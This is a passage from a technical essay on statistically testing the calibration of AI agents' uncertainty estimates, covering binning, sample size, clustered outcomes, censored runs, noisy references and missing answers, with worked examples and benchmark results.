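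Their other recommendation, the coverage width-based criterion, is harder to defend. It combines overall coverage with average width, and an agent can manipulate any score built from those two numbers through the trade between easy and hard jobs.

### The ten jobs in three bins

The ten invented jobs fall into three bins by stated standard deviation. RMV, RMSE and the standard deviations are in hours.

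| Stated standard deviation | Jobs | RMV | RMSE | RMSE/RMV | Average z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.39 | 3.77 |
| 3 to 4 | 2, 5, 6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 5 to 10 | 4, 8, 10 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 1.14 | 2.10 |

Errors grow with stated uncertainty, and the ENCE is 0.22. An honest agent with normal errors would average an ENCE of roughly a third on these bins, so this result is better than an honest agent would usually get with so few cases. With three errors from an honest agent and equal stated spreads, the ratio of RMSE to RMV falls between 0.27 and 1.77 in 95% of samples. If an agent's stated spreads were half the true ones, the ratio would still fall in that range about half the time.

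The first bin looks worse by z squared than by the ratio. Its z squared averages 3.77, and an honest agent with normal errors would average that much or more on four jobs only about once in 200 tries. The ratio looks less bad because the bin mixes standard deviations of 1 and 2 hours, so the ratio compares job 9's miss with the bin's typical spread of 1.6 hours instead of the 1 hour stated for that job. This is an example of Pernot's warning that wide bins bring back some of the weakness of overall averages.

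Without job 9, though, the bin's average z squared is 1.82, which chance would produce about one time in seven. The result also depends on the choice of bins. If the first bin held only the two jobs with a stated standard deviation of 1 hour, its ratio would rise from 1.39 to 2.61. An evaluator who sets the boundaries after seeing the errors can find a fault in almost any agent.

### Published predictions that pass only on average

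Pernot's primer rechecks published predictions of materials properties whose uncertainties other researchers had already corrected. After the correction, the variance of z was statistically compatible with 1 in all but one of the eight sets, but the results were worse when checked bin by bin. For a simple linear model, the largest uncertainties were about twice what they should have been, while some smaller ones were too small, so the two errors offset each other in the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better, but their smallest uncertainties were 50% too large in one dataset and up to 100% too large in another. Pernot found the original plots overoptimistic because they had few bins and no error bars.

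All these checks group cases by stated uncertainty, which Pernot calls testing consistency. Testing adaptivity means grouping them by features of the case, such as the kind of task. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it always states a standard deviation of 5 hours, but the true figure for its errors is 1 hour on coding jobs and 7 on design jobs, with equal numbers of each. The mean squared error is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, which matches the stated 5 hours squared. Binning by stated uncertainty can't reveal the fault because every case has the same stated uncertainty, but scoring coding and design jobs separately does.

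Something similar happened with the 13,885 molecular energies. The variance of z was 0.96 overall, and the usual plot of RMSE against stated spread showed no major problem. Pernot sorted the molecules by mass instead and found that the stated uncertainties were 40 to 80% too large for molecules lighter than 120 daltons (the unit of molecular mass). They seemed about 20% too small above 130, although few molecules were that heavy. Most of the molecules weighed between 120 and 130 daltons, where the uncertainties were about right, so these molecules dominated the averages.

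The same check works for ranges, with coverage in place of squared error. Pernot looked at 68% and 95% ranges whose width depended on how far each case was from the model's training data. Two ways of measuring that distance both gave the right coverage overall, but with one of them, coverage was well above the target at some distances and well below it at others.

An honest agent always passes a consistency test in the long run, but it can fail an adaptivity test if the evaluator groups the jobs by something the agent didn't know. If nobody told the agent which jobs were design jobs, 5 hours was a reasonable answer for all of them. The failure still matters to a manager who knows which jobs those were, but the remedy is to tell the agent. Grouping jobs by their outcome is never fair, for the same reason that scoring only the disasters is unfair.

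### When a few huge errors decide the result

Squaring gives large errors great influence, so a few of them can distort every measure in this section when errors have heavy tails. If errors are normal and the stated standard deviations are correct, z squared has a variance of 2. If errors instead follow Student's t with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, the variance is 8, so an evaluator needs four times as many cases for an equally precise average. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the variance is infinite and the usual margins of error are invalid.

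*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) shows that heavy tails can make two calibration checks disagree. One compares the mean squared error with the average stated variance, and the other compares the average z squared with 1. Both should give the same verdict on a calibrated system. On nine published datasets, each with at least 2,000 cases, the verdicts differed for five. On 33 more datasets, they agreed for only 14.

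Simulations helped explain the disagreement. Pernot generated sets of 5,000 calibrated cases and calculated 95% margins of error by bootstrapping (redrawing cases from the data at random to see how much the result varies). When only the stated uncertainties had heavy tails, the test on z squared passed 95% of the calibrated sets, as it should, but the comparison of squared errors with stated variances passed fewer than 80% in the most extreme case. A few very large stated uncertainties can dominate an average variance, but they have little effect on the z squared test because dividing by them gives small values. When the standardised errors themselves had very heavy tails, both tests passed as few as 65% of the calibrated sets.

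Outliers can also hide a fault. One of the 33 datasets had a huge average z squared but still passed because its outliers made the margin of error so wide. Pernot prefers z squared to the comparison of averages but doesn't consider it fully reliable. The ENCE has the same weakness, because sorting by stated uncertainty groups similar variances but doesn't reduce the effect of extreme errors within a bin.

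In software jobs, a few overruns may be many times the estimate. Coverage within each bin is a steadier check for these jobs because a huge overrun counts as only one miss. The evaluator should then list the largest misses separately.

### Why correlation is a poor score

The correlation between stated uncertainty and the size of the error, calculated without bins, would not come close to 1 even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose standard deviations of 1 and 2 are equally common, every stated standard deviation is correct and the errors are normal. Each absolute error is then S|Z|, where S is the stated standard deviation and Z is a standard normal random variable, so errors vary by chance even among estimates with the same S.

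- The average of |Z| is √(2/π), or 0.798, and S has a variance of 0.25, so the covariance of S and S|Z| is 0.25 × 0.798 = 0.199.
- The standard deviation of S is 0.5.
- The variance of S|Z| is 2.5 − (1.5 × 0.798)² = 1.068, so its standard deviation is 1.033.

The correlation is 0.199/(0.5 × 1.033), or about 0.39. No honest forecaster can expect a higher correlation on these cases, because even a job with a large standard deviation often turns out close to the estimate.

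The ceiling also depends on the mix of jobs. If the standard deviations were 1 and 10 instead of 1 and 2, a system that reported them correctly would score 0.64. With normal errors, the ceiling approaches but never reaches 0.80 as the standard deviations become more varied. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore be the highest possible on one set of jobs and mediocre on another.

Correlation also doesn't detect overconfidence. If the agent divided all its standard deviations by 100, the correlation would stay at 0.39. With only two levels of standard deviation, it would stay the same for any two values in the same order, even 0.10 and 0.11.

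Correlation does show whether the agent can tell risky jobs from safe ones, but a confidence curve shows this more clearly. The evaluator removes cases step by step, starting with those that have the largest stated uncertainties, and recalculates the RMSE of the rest. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the RMSE starts at 1.58. Once the half with the larger stated values is removed, the RMSE falls to 1 for the honest agent but rises to 2 for the swapped one.

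Some software compares this curve with an "oracle" that removes cases in order of their actual errors. Pernot advises against this comparison, because a forecaster could match the oracle only by knowing the size of every error in advance. The better comparison is with a curve computed from errors simulated using the agent's stated standard deviations. That curve starts at the RMSE those standard deviations imply, so the comparison, unlike a correlation, also shows when all the stated uncertainties are too small.

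## How many outcomes does a verdict need?

Two standard tests give opposite verdicts on the ten invented jobs. The first counts hits, meaning outcomes inside the stated ranges. If each of an agent's 90% ranges has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and the jobs are independent, the number of hits in ten follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or fewer is 0.07. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the agent passes, as it did on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

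The variance test adds the squared standardised errors. For an honest agent with normal errors, the sum over ten jobs follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 10. The sum here is 23.4. An honest agent would get a sum at least that high with a probability of 0.009, so this agent fails. It would still fail if the evaluator doubled the probability to allow for running two tests.

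The tests disagree because only the variance test uses the size of each miss. If job 9 had taken 8 hours instead of 9.1, it would still have been a miss, but the variance test's probability would have risen to 0.06. Jobs 4 and 9 make up two thirds of the sum. Without job 9, the probability is 0.13.

Using the size of misses makes the test more powerful, but also more dependent on the assumption that errors are normal. If the stated standard deviation is correct and errors are normal, a miss at least as large as job 9's, relative to that standard deviation, happens about once in 500 forecasts. If errors instead follow Student's t with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, it happens about once in 100. Pernot warns that the chi-squared test is not robust to non-normal errors. An evaluator can drop the assumption by estimating the margin of error from the spread of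 the ten z squared values. Their average of 2.34 then has a standard error of 1.01, so it is only 1.3 standard errors above 1.

This agent stated normal distributions, so a test that assumes them is fair. The rejection counts against those distributions, though not necessarily against their standard deviations.

### What a small sample can detect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a fault when one exists. The table gives the power of the hit count for 90% ranges, with the threshold set so that an honest agent fails at most 5% of the time.

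| Outcomes | Reject at this many hits or fewer | Honest agent fails | Power if true coverage is 85% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.3% | 5% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.3% | 17% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5% | 21% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 84 | 4.0% | 43% | 87% | over 99% |

With 20 outcomes, an agent whose 90% ranges contain only 80% of outcomes still passes 63% of the time, although it misses twice as often as it should. A pass on a small sample is therefore very weak evidence of calibration. The test also loses some power because hits come in whole numbers. With ten outcomes, failing agents with seven or fewer hits would fail 7% of calibrated agents, which is over the 5% allowed. The evaluator has to lower the cutoff to six, which fails far fewer than 5%.

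The variance test does better if errors are normal. With 20 outcomes, it has about a 52% chance of detecting standard deviations so small that coverage falls to 80%, and about a 90% chance if coverage falls to 70%. It is still imprecise, because an honest agent's average z squared over 20 jobs falls between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of samples. Even over 100 jobs, the range is 0.74 to 1.30.

Ranges at the 99% level are almost untestable on small samples, because an honest agent's ranges miss only once in a hundred jobs on average. Over 20 jobs, an honest agent has an 82% chance of no misses, but an agent that misses ten times as often still has a 12% chance. The evaluator needs at least two misses to reject an agent, since 18% of honest agents would have one or more. An agent whose true coverage is 95% produces two or more only 26% of the time, and detecting that fault with 80% power takes about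 110 outcomes. Detecting ranges that are too wide also takes many outcomes. Pernot calculated that it takes at least 150 to distinguish true coverage of 99% from a target of 95% with the same power.

Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect. Epstein and colleagues' models gave 99% ranges that contained only 65% of the correct answers. A test with ten independent questions would detect overconfidence that large 91% of the time.

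### Outcomes that share their luck

All these figures assume independent outcomes. Suppose jobs 3, 4 and 9 used the same codebase and all overran because its documentation was wrong. The evaluator might reasonably count them as a single miss, which leaves one miss in eight independent outcomes and no evidence against an honest agent.

The usual correction comes from survey research. Suppose n outcomes come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ. If each outcome has variance σ², the variance of a group's average is

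(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because each outcome also varies together with the m − 1 others. The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0, every outcome counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single outcome. For any positive ρ, the effective sample size never exceeds the number of groups divided by ρ, however many outcomes each group contains.

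Asking a model the same thing repeatedly therefore adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times each, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Questions built from a common template have a similar problem. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, each rule generated about 45 questions, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.90. The design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of about 130. Correcting for this widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models that scored within a point of each other were no longer distinguishable.

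The right ρ depends on what the evaluator is measuring. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that for a cutoff, such as the score that 90% of pupils fall below, ρ should measure how strongly scores tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. This can differ from the correlation between the scores themselves. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

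The same is true of forecast errors. For example, 200 jobs might come in groups of four, with honest normal forecasts and a correlation of 0.6 between errors in the same group.

| What the evaluator estimates | Correlation that matters | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (average z) | 0.60 | 71 |
| Average z squared | 0.36 | 96 |
| Coverage of 90% ranges | 0.23 | 117 |

Using the correlation between errors would be too cautious for coverage here, but in other cases it can be far too optimistic. Noonan constructs pairs of values between 0 and 1 that are identical half the time and mirrored (x and 1 − x) the other half, so their correlation is zero. If these were PIT values, both outcomes in a pair would be equally far from the stated median, so their central ranges would both hit or both miss, and each pair would count as one outcome. A codebase could have a similar effect if it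 made some jobs much faster than expected and others much slower.

When groups differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the average group size as a reasonable approximation for m. Noonan's formula instead uses the sum of squared sizes divided by the sum of sizes, which gives large groups more weight. Suppose nine runs supply 5 estimates each and a tenth supplies 55, with a correlation of 0.5 within each run. The average size of 10 gives an effective sample of about 18, while the weighted size of 32.5 gives about 6.

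An unforeseen shock can put every job into one group. If an outage affects 20 jobs in the same week and their hits have a correlation of 0.3, the jobs provide about as much information as three independent outcomes. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from those 20 jobs alone, because that requires several groups to compare. Spreading the jobs over different weeks and codebases protects against this better than any formula.

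### How much data BAGEN has

Lin and colleagues ran each agent 128 times on three of BAGEN's tasks and 64 times on software repairs, and asked for a new estimate after every turn except the last. They report 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each pairing of model and task, but their average turn counts imply far fewer, from about 100 to about 1,400, so the reported figure is probably each model's total over all four tasks. For software repairs, they capped each model at 512 estimates so that long runs would not contribute too many highly correlated ones.

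The correlation between hits within a run isn't reported, so the table shows results for three possible values. These results are calculated as if every run had the same number of estimates.

| Correlation within a run | 2,500 estimates from 128 runs | 1,408 estimates from 128 runs | 512 estimates from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 531 | 469 | 213 |
| 0.5 | 244 | 235 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 141 | 141 | 70 |

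The uncertainty about the total matters little, because at a correlation of 0.5 or more, 2,500 estimates provide barely more information than 1,408 from the same number of runs.

The correlation within runs matters much more for comparing models. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained 44.3% of outcomes and Claude Opus 4.7's contained 30.3%. BAGEN scores ranges only on successful runs, which leaves about 37 runs for GPT-5.2 and 46 for Opus. With eight estimates per run, the difference is 3.7 standard errors if all the estimates are independent, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If estimates from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just below the threshold.

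### Comparing two agents

Evaluators should give both agents the same jobs and subtract one score from the other on each job. A job that is hard to predict tends to worsen both agents' scores, so subtracting removes some of the noise. The Diebold–Mariano test then divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal curve. According to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, the test is still the standard way to compare two forecasters, and it works with scores such as the CRPS.

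The ten jobs don't establish which agent is better on either the log score or the CRPS. Agent B, whose standard deviations were twice agent A's, had the better average log score by 0.18. The standard error of that difference is 0.38 with pairing and 0.48 without, so B's lead is at most about half a standard error. A had the better CRPS by 0.18 hours, with a standard error of 0.29 hours.

Evaluators can calculate how large a difference they could have detected. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with AI code editing, uses this formula for the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power:

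(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences and the two t values are quantiles of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the log scores of A and B, s is 1.20 and the result is 1.19, more than six times the observed difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.18 would take about 330 jobs.

A few extreme misses can dominate the log score. B leads by 2.91 on job 9 alone, but by only 1.84 in total over all ten jobs. Without job 9, A would lead by an average of 0.12 per job. A larger miss on job 9 would not have made the difference significant. When one difference is enormous and the others are negligible, the average difference and its standard error are both about equal to the enormous difference divided by the number of jobs, so their ratio is about 1 however bad the miss. A test can therefore find no significant difference even when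 one forecast was wildly wrong.

Comparing scores is also a slow way to detect one agent's overconfidence. Suppose errors are normal, and one agent states correct standard deviations while the other states standard deviations half as large as they should be. Comparing their log scores takes about 55 jobs to reach 80% power, whereas the variance test, applied to the overconfident agent alone, detects the fault 92% of the time with ten jobs. The variance test's threshold is based on the modest scatter of a correctly calibrated agent's errors, while the comparison has to overcome the much larger scatter in the overconfident agent's scores. The comparison is still better for choosing between two imperfect agents because it doesn't require normal errors.

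Grouped jobs need a clustered standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for paired differences:

1. Subtract the average difference from each job's difference.
2. Add up the results within each group.
3. Square the group totals and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of jobs.

If jobs 3, 4 and 9 share a codebase and the others are unrelated, this correction raises the standard error of B's lead by 39%. The increase can be much larger on real tests. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found clustered standard errors three times the ordinary ones.

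Overlap in time also creates dependence. Lerch and colleagues describe a version of the Diebold–Mariano test for forecasts made several steps ahead, whose standard error includes the correlations between nearby score differences. An agent that forecasts five jobs before the first one ends has a similar problem, because one unexpected event can affect all five.

Running the same tasks more often averages out the randomness in individual runs, but not the randomness in which tasks the evaluator chose. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 9 complete runs per agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. In Miller's example, where scores are yes-or-no and tasks of every difficulty are equally common, unlimited repeats would remove two thirds of the variance, and only new tasks could reduce the rest.

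### Error bars on a few dozen outcomes

The Diebold–Mariano test relies on averages being approximately normal, which is guaranteed only for large samples. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) therefore advises using as many outcomes as possible. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2021) mentions permutation tests as an alternative. A simple version repeatedly swaps the two agents' scores on randomly chosen jobs and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. For A and B on the log score, this happens roughly 70% of the time.

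The normal approximation is especially poor for coverage. It gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed coverage and n is the number of outcomes. If all 20 of an agent's ranges contain the outcome, the margin is zero, which seems to prove that coverage is exactly 100%. If an agent's ranges really do contain the outcome 90% of the time, 95% intervals computed this way from 20 outcomes include that true coverage only 88% of the time.

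Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this problem is general. They simulated language-model tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors and paired comparisons had the same weakness on small samples. These results conflict with Miller's general advice to use the normal approximation, although Miller assumes many questions.

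For a single proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is

[p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)] / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval for 20 hits out of 20 is 84% to 100%. Over repeated samples of 20 well-calibrated 90% ranges, the interval contains the true coverage 96% of the time. It is still an approximation, and for seven hits in ten it runs from 40% to 89%, which just excludes the 90% that the binomial test did not reject.

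Bootstrapping does not solve the problem, because the redrawn samples can't include a miss larger than those already seen. With ten jobs, about 35% of the redrawn samples leave out job 9. The usual bootstrap interval for an average of ten values is also about 18% narrower than one based on Student's t, because it doesn't account for the error in estimating the scatter from so few values. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals too narrow almost everywhere in simulations with fewer than 100 items. One smoothed version avoided this on numerical scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

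Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo recommends paired comparisons, and for paired yes-or-no results, such as whether two agents' ranges hit on the same jobs, the software uses an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price. That interval had better worst-case coverage in the simulations than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose. These recommendations suit hit rates better than log scores, because Arawjo mainly tested scores with fixed limits, and log scores have no upper limit.

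### Prior beliefs and pooling

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the agent's true coverage and updates it with the outcomes. It can directly give the probability that the agent's coverage is at least 90%, which is what a manager is likely to ask. With few outcomes, though, this probability depends heavily on the starting distribution.

Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Doing the same for coverage, an evaluator who sees seven hits in ten jobs would put the chance that true coverage is 90% or more at 2%. The starting assumption gave that only a 10% chance before any data, so the 2% isn't necessarily stronger evidence than the binomial test's 0.07. An evaluator who trusts the agent more might start with a belief equivalent to having seen 18 hits in 20 earlier jobs. The chance that coverage is at least 90% is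 then 58% before the ten jobs and 16% after them. Reporting both results shows how much of the verdict comes from the data.

Good simulation results for Bayesian intervals call for the same caution. In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which guarantees correct coverage on average. They also tested mismatched assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal approximation, and often did better.

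Pooling lets an evaluator use results from one kind of job to judge another. In the model that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions, each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate θ. A number d controls how similar the groups are. Applied to coverage, with θ and d known, the estimate for a group with h hits in n outcomes is

(h + dθ)/(n + d).

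Suppose overall coverage is 80% and d is 10. If a group of five design jobs has two hits, its raw coverage is 40%, but its pooled estimate is 67%. Pooling prevents an evaluator from rating an agent's design forecasts as poor because of three misses.

The evaluator has to estimate d, which takes many groups. With few groups, the assumed prior largely determines the estimate. The correlation between outcomes in the same group is 1/(1 + d), and Bowyer and colleagues use a prior for d that gives a median correlation of 0.59. A correlation that high may be reasonable for several questions about one text, but it would be high for the hits of unrelated coding jobs.

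Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one group to be worse than another. If the agent has never worked on design, results from coding jobs may be a poor guide to how it will do there. If its true coverage on design jobs is 40%, the pooled estimate will at first be well above that. After 50 design jobs with 20 hits, the estimate would fall to 47%.

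## What if the outcome is cut off, badly measured or chosen by the agent?

The checks so far assume that the recorded outcomes can be trusted. But an evaluator may have stopped some jobs early, measured the results inaccurately, or seen results only for the jobs that the agent chose to answer or was able to finish. The agent may even have decided the outcome. Collecting data on more jobs doesn't fix any of these problems.

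### Runs that hit a limit

Suppose an evaluator stops every job at 30 hours. An agent believes, correctly, that job lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours, so 22% of jobs will reach the limit. If the evaluator drops those jobs, the rest average 11.4 hours. An agent that reports an exponential distribution with that mean then gets a better expected log score than the honest agent (3.43 versus 3.57, where lower is better). Dropping stopped jobs therefore favours agents that predict short jobs, for the same reason that scoring only disasters favours agents that predict disasters.

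The evaluator does know something about a stopped job, namely that it needed more than 30 hours. Statisticians call this a censored outcome. The log score can use it by taking the probability that the agent gave to a run longer than the limit c:

- −log f(y) if the job finished at time y;
- −log(1 − F(c)) if the evaluator stopped it at c.

Here f is the stated density and F is the stated cumulative probability. The honest agent gave a 22% chance to a run of more than 30 hours, so each stopped job adds 1.5 to its total. The agent that stated a mean of 11.4 hours gave such a run a 7% chance, so each stopped job adds 2.6 to its total.

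Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive this score from a general principle, which is to cut off the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then apply an ordinary proper score. After the cut, all the probability beyond 30 hours becomes a single result, "still running at 30 hours", and the evaluator can always see whether it happened. For the CRPS, the principle means adding up the squared gaps only as far as the limit:

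∫₀ᶜ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the indicator stays at 0 throughout for a stopped job. This is the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1 below the limit and 0 above it.

A small change to the formula can make it improper. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a CRPS that stops at the limit for unfinished jobs but continues past it for finished ones, and described it as proper. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it is not. This version penalizes any probability the agent put beyond the limit when a job finishes, but gives no credit for that probability when a job is still running at the limit. The table shows the effect on an agent that has to state an exponential curve.

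| Treatment of stopped jobs | Stated mean with the best expected score (true mean 20 hours) |
|---|---|
| Drop them, log score | 11.4 |
| Record them as taking exactly 30 hours, log score | 15.5 |
| CRPS from *Countdown Regression* | 17.1 |
| Censored log score | 20 |
| CRPS stopped at the limit for every job | 20 |

If the evaluator had stopped job 9 of the ten invented jobs at 8 hours, two of agent A's standard deviations above the forecast, A's log score would have been 3.78, because A gave a longer run only a 2.3% chance. Agent B, with twice the standard deviation, would have scored 1.84. The CRPS up to the limit would have been 1.45 hours for A and 1.19 for B. B would still have done better on both scores, but its lead on the log score would have shrunk from 2.91 to 1.94, because the evaluator would not have known how far the job overran.

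Both corrected scores are proper if the evaluator fixes the limit in advance. If limits vary, they must not depend on how long the job would have taken, except through what the agent already knew when it made its forecast. A supervisor who stops jobs that look hopeless breaks this condition, because those jobs would probably have run longer than others that had reached the same point. Lin and colleagues test such a policy, which ends a run as soon as the agent calls the task impossible. According to Jonkers and colleagues, evaluators generally can't tell from the recorded data alone how large the resulting distortion is.

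The log score is also easier to use when limits vary, because it requires the limit only for jobs that were still running. The CRPS requires it for finished jobs too, or else a separate estimate of how limits are distributed. That estimate must not come from the agent's own forecast, because in simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, several scores that used the forecast to fill in missing information ranked a false distribution above the true one.

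No correction can recover what happens after the limit. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the censored log score is strictly proper, but only for what the evaluator can observe. If one agent expects all the unfinished jobs to end within 40 hours and another expects them to take 300, both get the same score as long as they agree about everything up to 30 hours. The honest agent's 95% quantile is 60 hours, so a test that stops at 30 can't check it. The evaluator can still include stopped jobs in a PIT histogram by spreading each one's weight evenly between F(c) and 1, but the top of the histogram will then look flat whatever the agent believed about very long runs.

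Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time and stopped runs at twice the longest time requested for the task. Of about 2,000 runs, 41 hit that limit. They kept those runs, which was better than dropping the worst overruns, but the recorded times are only lower bounds on how long the agents would have worked. Their forecasting test avoided this problem because its runs had no time limit.

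BAGEN capped runs at 2,500 tokens on Sokoban and 3,500 on its search task. It describes the recorded runs as unconstrained but also states that a run over the cap is truncated and counts as a failure, so it is unclear how many long runs the caps removed or shortened. Because a cap can only affect the longest runs in these ways, it can't explain why the agents' ranges were too low more often than too high.

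### When the reference value is uncertain

Suppose an agent estimates how long jobs take and correctly reports a standard deviation of 4 hours for its errors, but the evaluator scores it against time sheets whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 hours. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 16 + 9 = 25. The agent will then look overconfident because of the errors in the time sheets. Its z squared will average 25/16, or 1.56, and its 90% ranges will contain only 81% of the recorded times.

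The remedy is to put both uncertainties in the denominator. Laboratories do this in proficiency tests, where an organiser sends them samples of the same material and compares their results with a reference value. With u for the agent's standard deviation and u_ref for that of the reference value, the zeta score is

ζ = (y − μ)/√(u² + u_ref²).

Organisers usually accept ζ values between −2 and 2. The E_n score has the same form but uses expanded uncertainties. These are usually twice the standard deviations, so the limits for E_n are −1 and 1. If the agent estimates 20 hours and the time sheet shows 29, the uncorrected z is 2.25, but ζ is 1.8 and E_n is 0.9, both within their limits.

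Like the average z squared, these scores are useful as checks but not for ranking agents. For ranking, the evaluator can widen the agent's distribution by the reference error and apply the log score to the result. For normal curves this gives

0.92 + log √(u² + u_ref²) + ζ²/2.

The score is proper because the widened curve is the agent's forecast of what the time sheet will show.

*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses another class of scores, introduced by Ferro, that account for errors in the reference data by estimating what the forecast would have scored against the truth. In the simplest case, the evaluator subtracts u_ref² from each squared error before dividing by u². In the time-sheet example, the average becomes (25 − 9)/16 = 1, as it should. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026)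 uses Ferro's scores because two reference datasets for past weather disagree. It scores the forecasts against each dataset in turn, treating the other as the truth and the difference between them as random error.

Errors in the reference values matter most when the predicted ranges are narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for population statistics, such as the share of people in a country with an extreme personality score. The reference values came from survey groups that had to meet a minimum size, for example 500 responses. At that size, a share near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A well-calibrated 95% range of plus or minus 5 points for the true share would then contain only about 86% of the survey values.

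The correction needs a reliable value for u_ref. Two independent measurements of the same job can provide one, because the variance of their difference is twice the error variance of a single measurement. However, the difference won't show any error that both measurements share. The formulas also assume that the agent's errors are independent of the reference errors. If the agent learned from the same faulty survey that supplies the reference values, it will seem more accurate than it is.

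A very noisy reference can also hide a badly wrong standard deviation. Suppose an agent claims a standard deviation of 1 hour when the true figure is 4. Against exact outcomes, its z squared would average 16, and a handful of jobs would be enough to reveal the fault. If the time sheets have errors with a standard deviation of 10 hours, ζ squared averages only 1.15, and the evaluator would need roughly 600 jobs to detect the fault reliably.

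### Answers that go missing

Hobor and colleagues asked each model 400 questions, at up to three levels of reasoning effort, and marked a response invalid unless it contained both an estimate and a range. The table shows how missing answers can make a model look better than it is.

| Model and effort | Invalid responses | Median error on valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, low | 88.8% | 5.9% |
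| DeepSeek-Reasoner, medium | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, high | 0% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 0% | 20.9% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner had the smallest median error in the study, but it answered only about 45 questions. On the rest, it used up its 2,000-token allowance while reasoning and returned nothing. Most other invalid responses were refusals or requests for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues consider appropriate when a model is unsure. In both cases, the questions that were answered were probably easier than average, and Hobor and colleagues list this selection as a limitation.

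An evaluator can at least report how much the missing answers could change coverage. Suppose an agent answers 75 of 100 questions and its 90% ranges contain 68 of those outcomes. Its coverage is 91% on the questions it answered. Over all 100 questions, coverage would be 68% if none of the missing ranges had contained the outcome and 93% if all of them had.

A fixed penalty for each non-answer still lets the agent choose its cases. If the penalty on the log score is 3, an agent with normally distributed beliefs does best by skipping every job where its standard deviation is above 4.9 hours. That may be what a manager wants from an agent that can hand difficult jobs to someone else, but the score then covers only the easier jobs.

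A default forecast works better. The evaluator fixes a distribution D in advance, such as the spread of past job lengths, and scores it whenever the agent doesn't answer. If the score is proper, an agent with belief Q expects to do at least as well by stating Q as by not answering and being scored on D.

BAGEN scores ranges only on successful runs, which is partly justified. It prompts the agent to say whether it can finish within the limit and, if so, how much more it will need, so the range is an estimate for successful runs. But scoring only these runs makes models hard to compare. On Sokoban, Qwen3-235B solved 7% of its 128 puzzles and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, so their ranges were scored on about 9 and 72 runs.

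The range score also gives agents a reason never to call a task impossible. That answer scores zero if the run succeeds, while a range costs nothing if the run fails. Lin and colleagues measure separately whether agents predict failure correctly, which limits the damage. One score could cover both parts if the agent stated a probability p of finishing and a density f for the cost if it does:

- −log p − log f(y) if the run succeeds at cost y;
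- −log(1 − p) if it fails.

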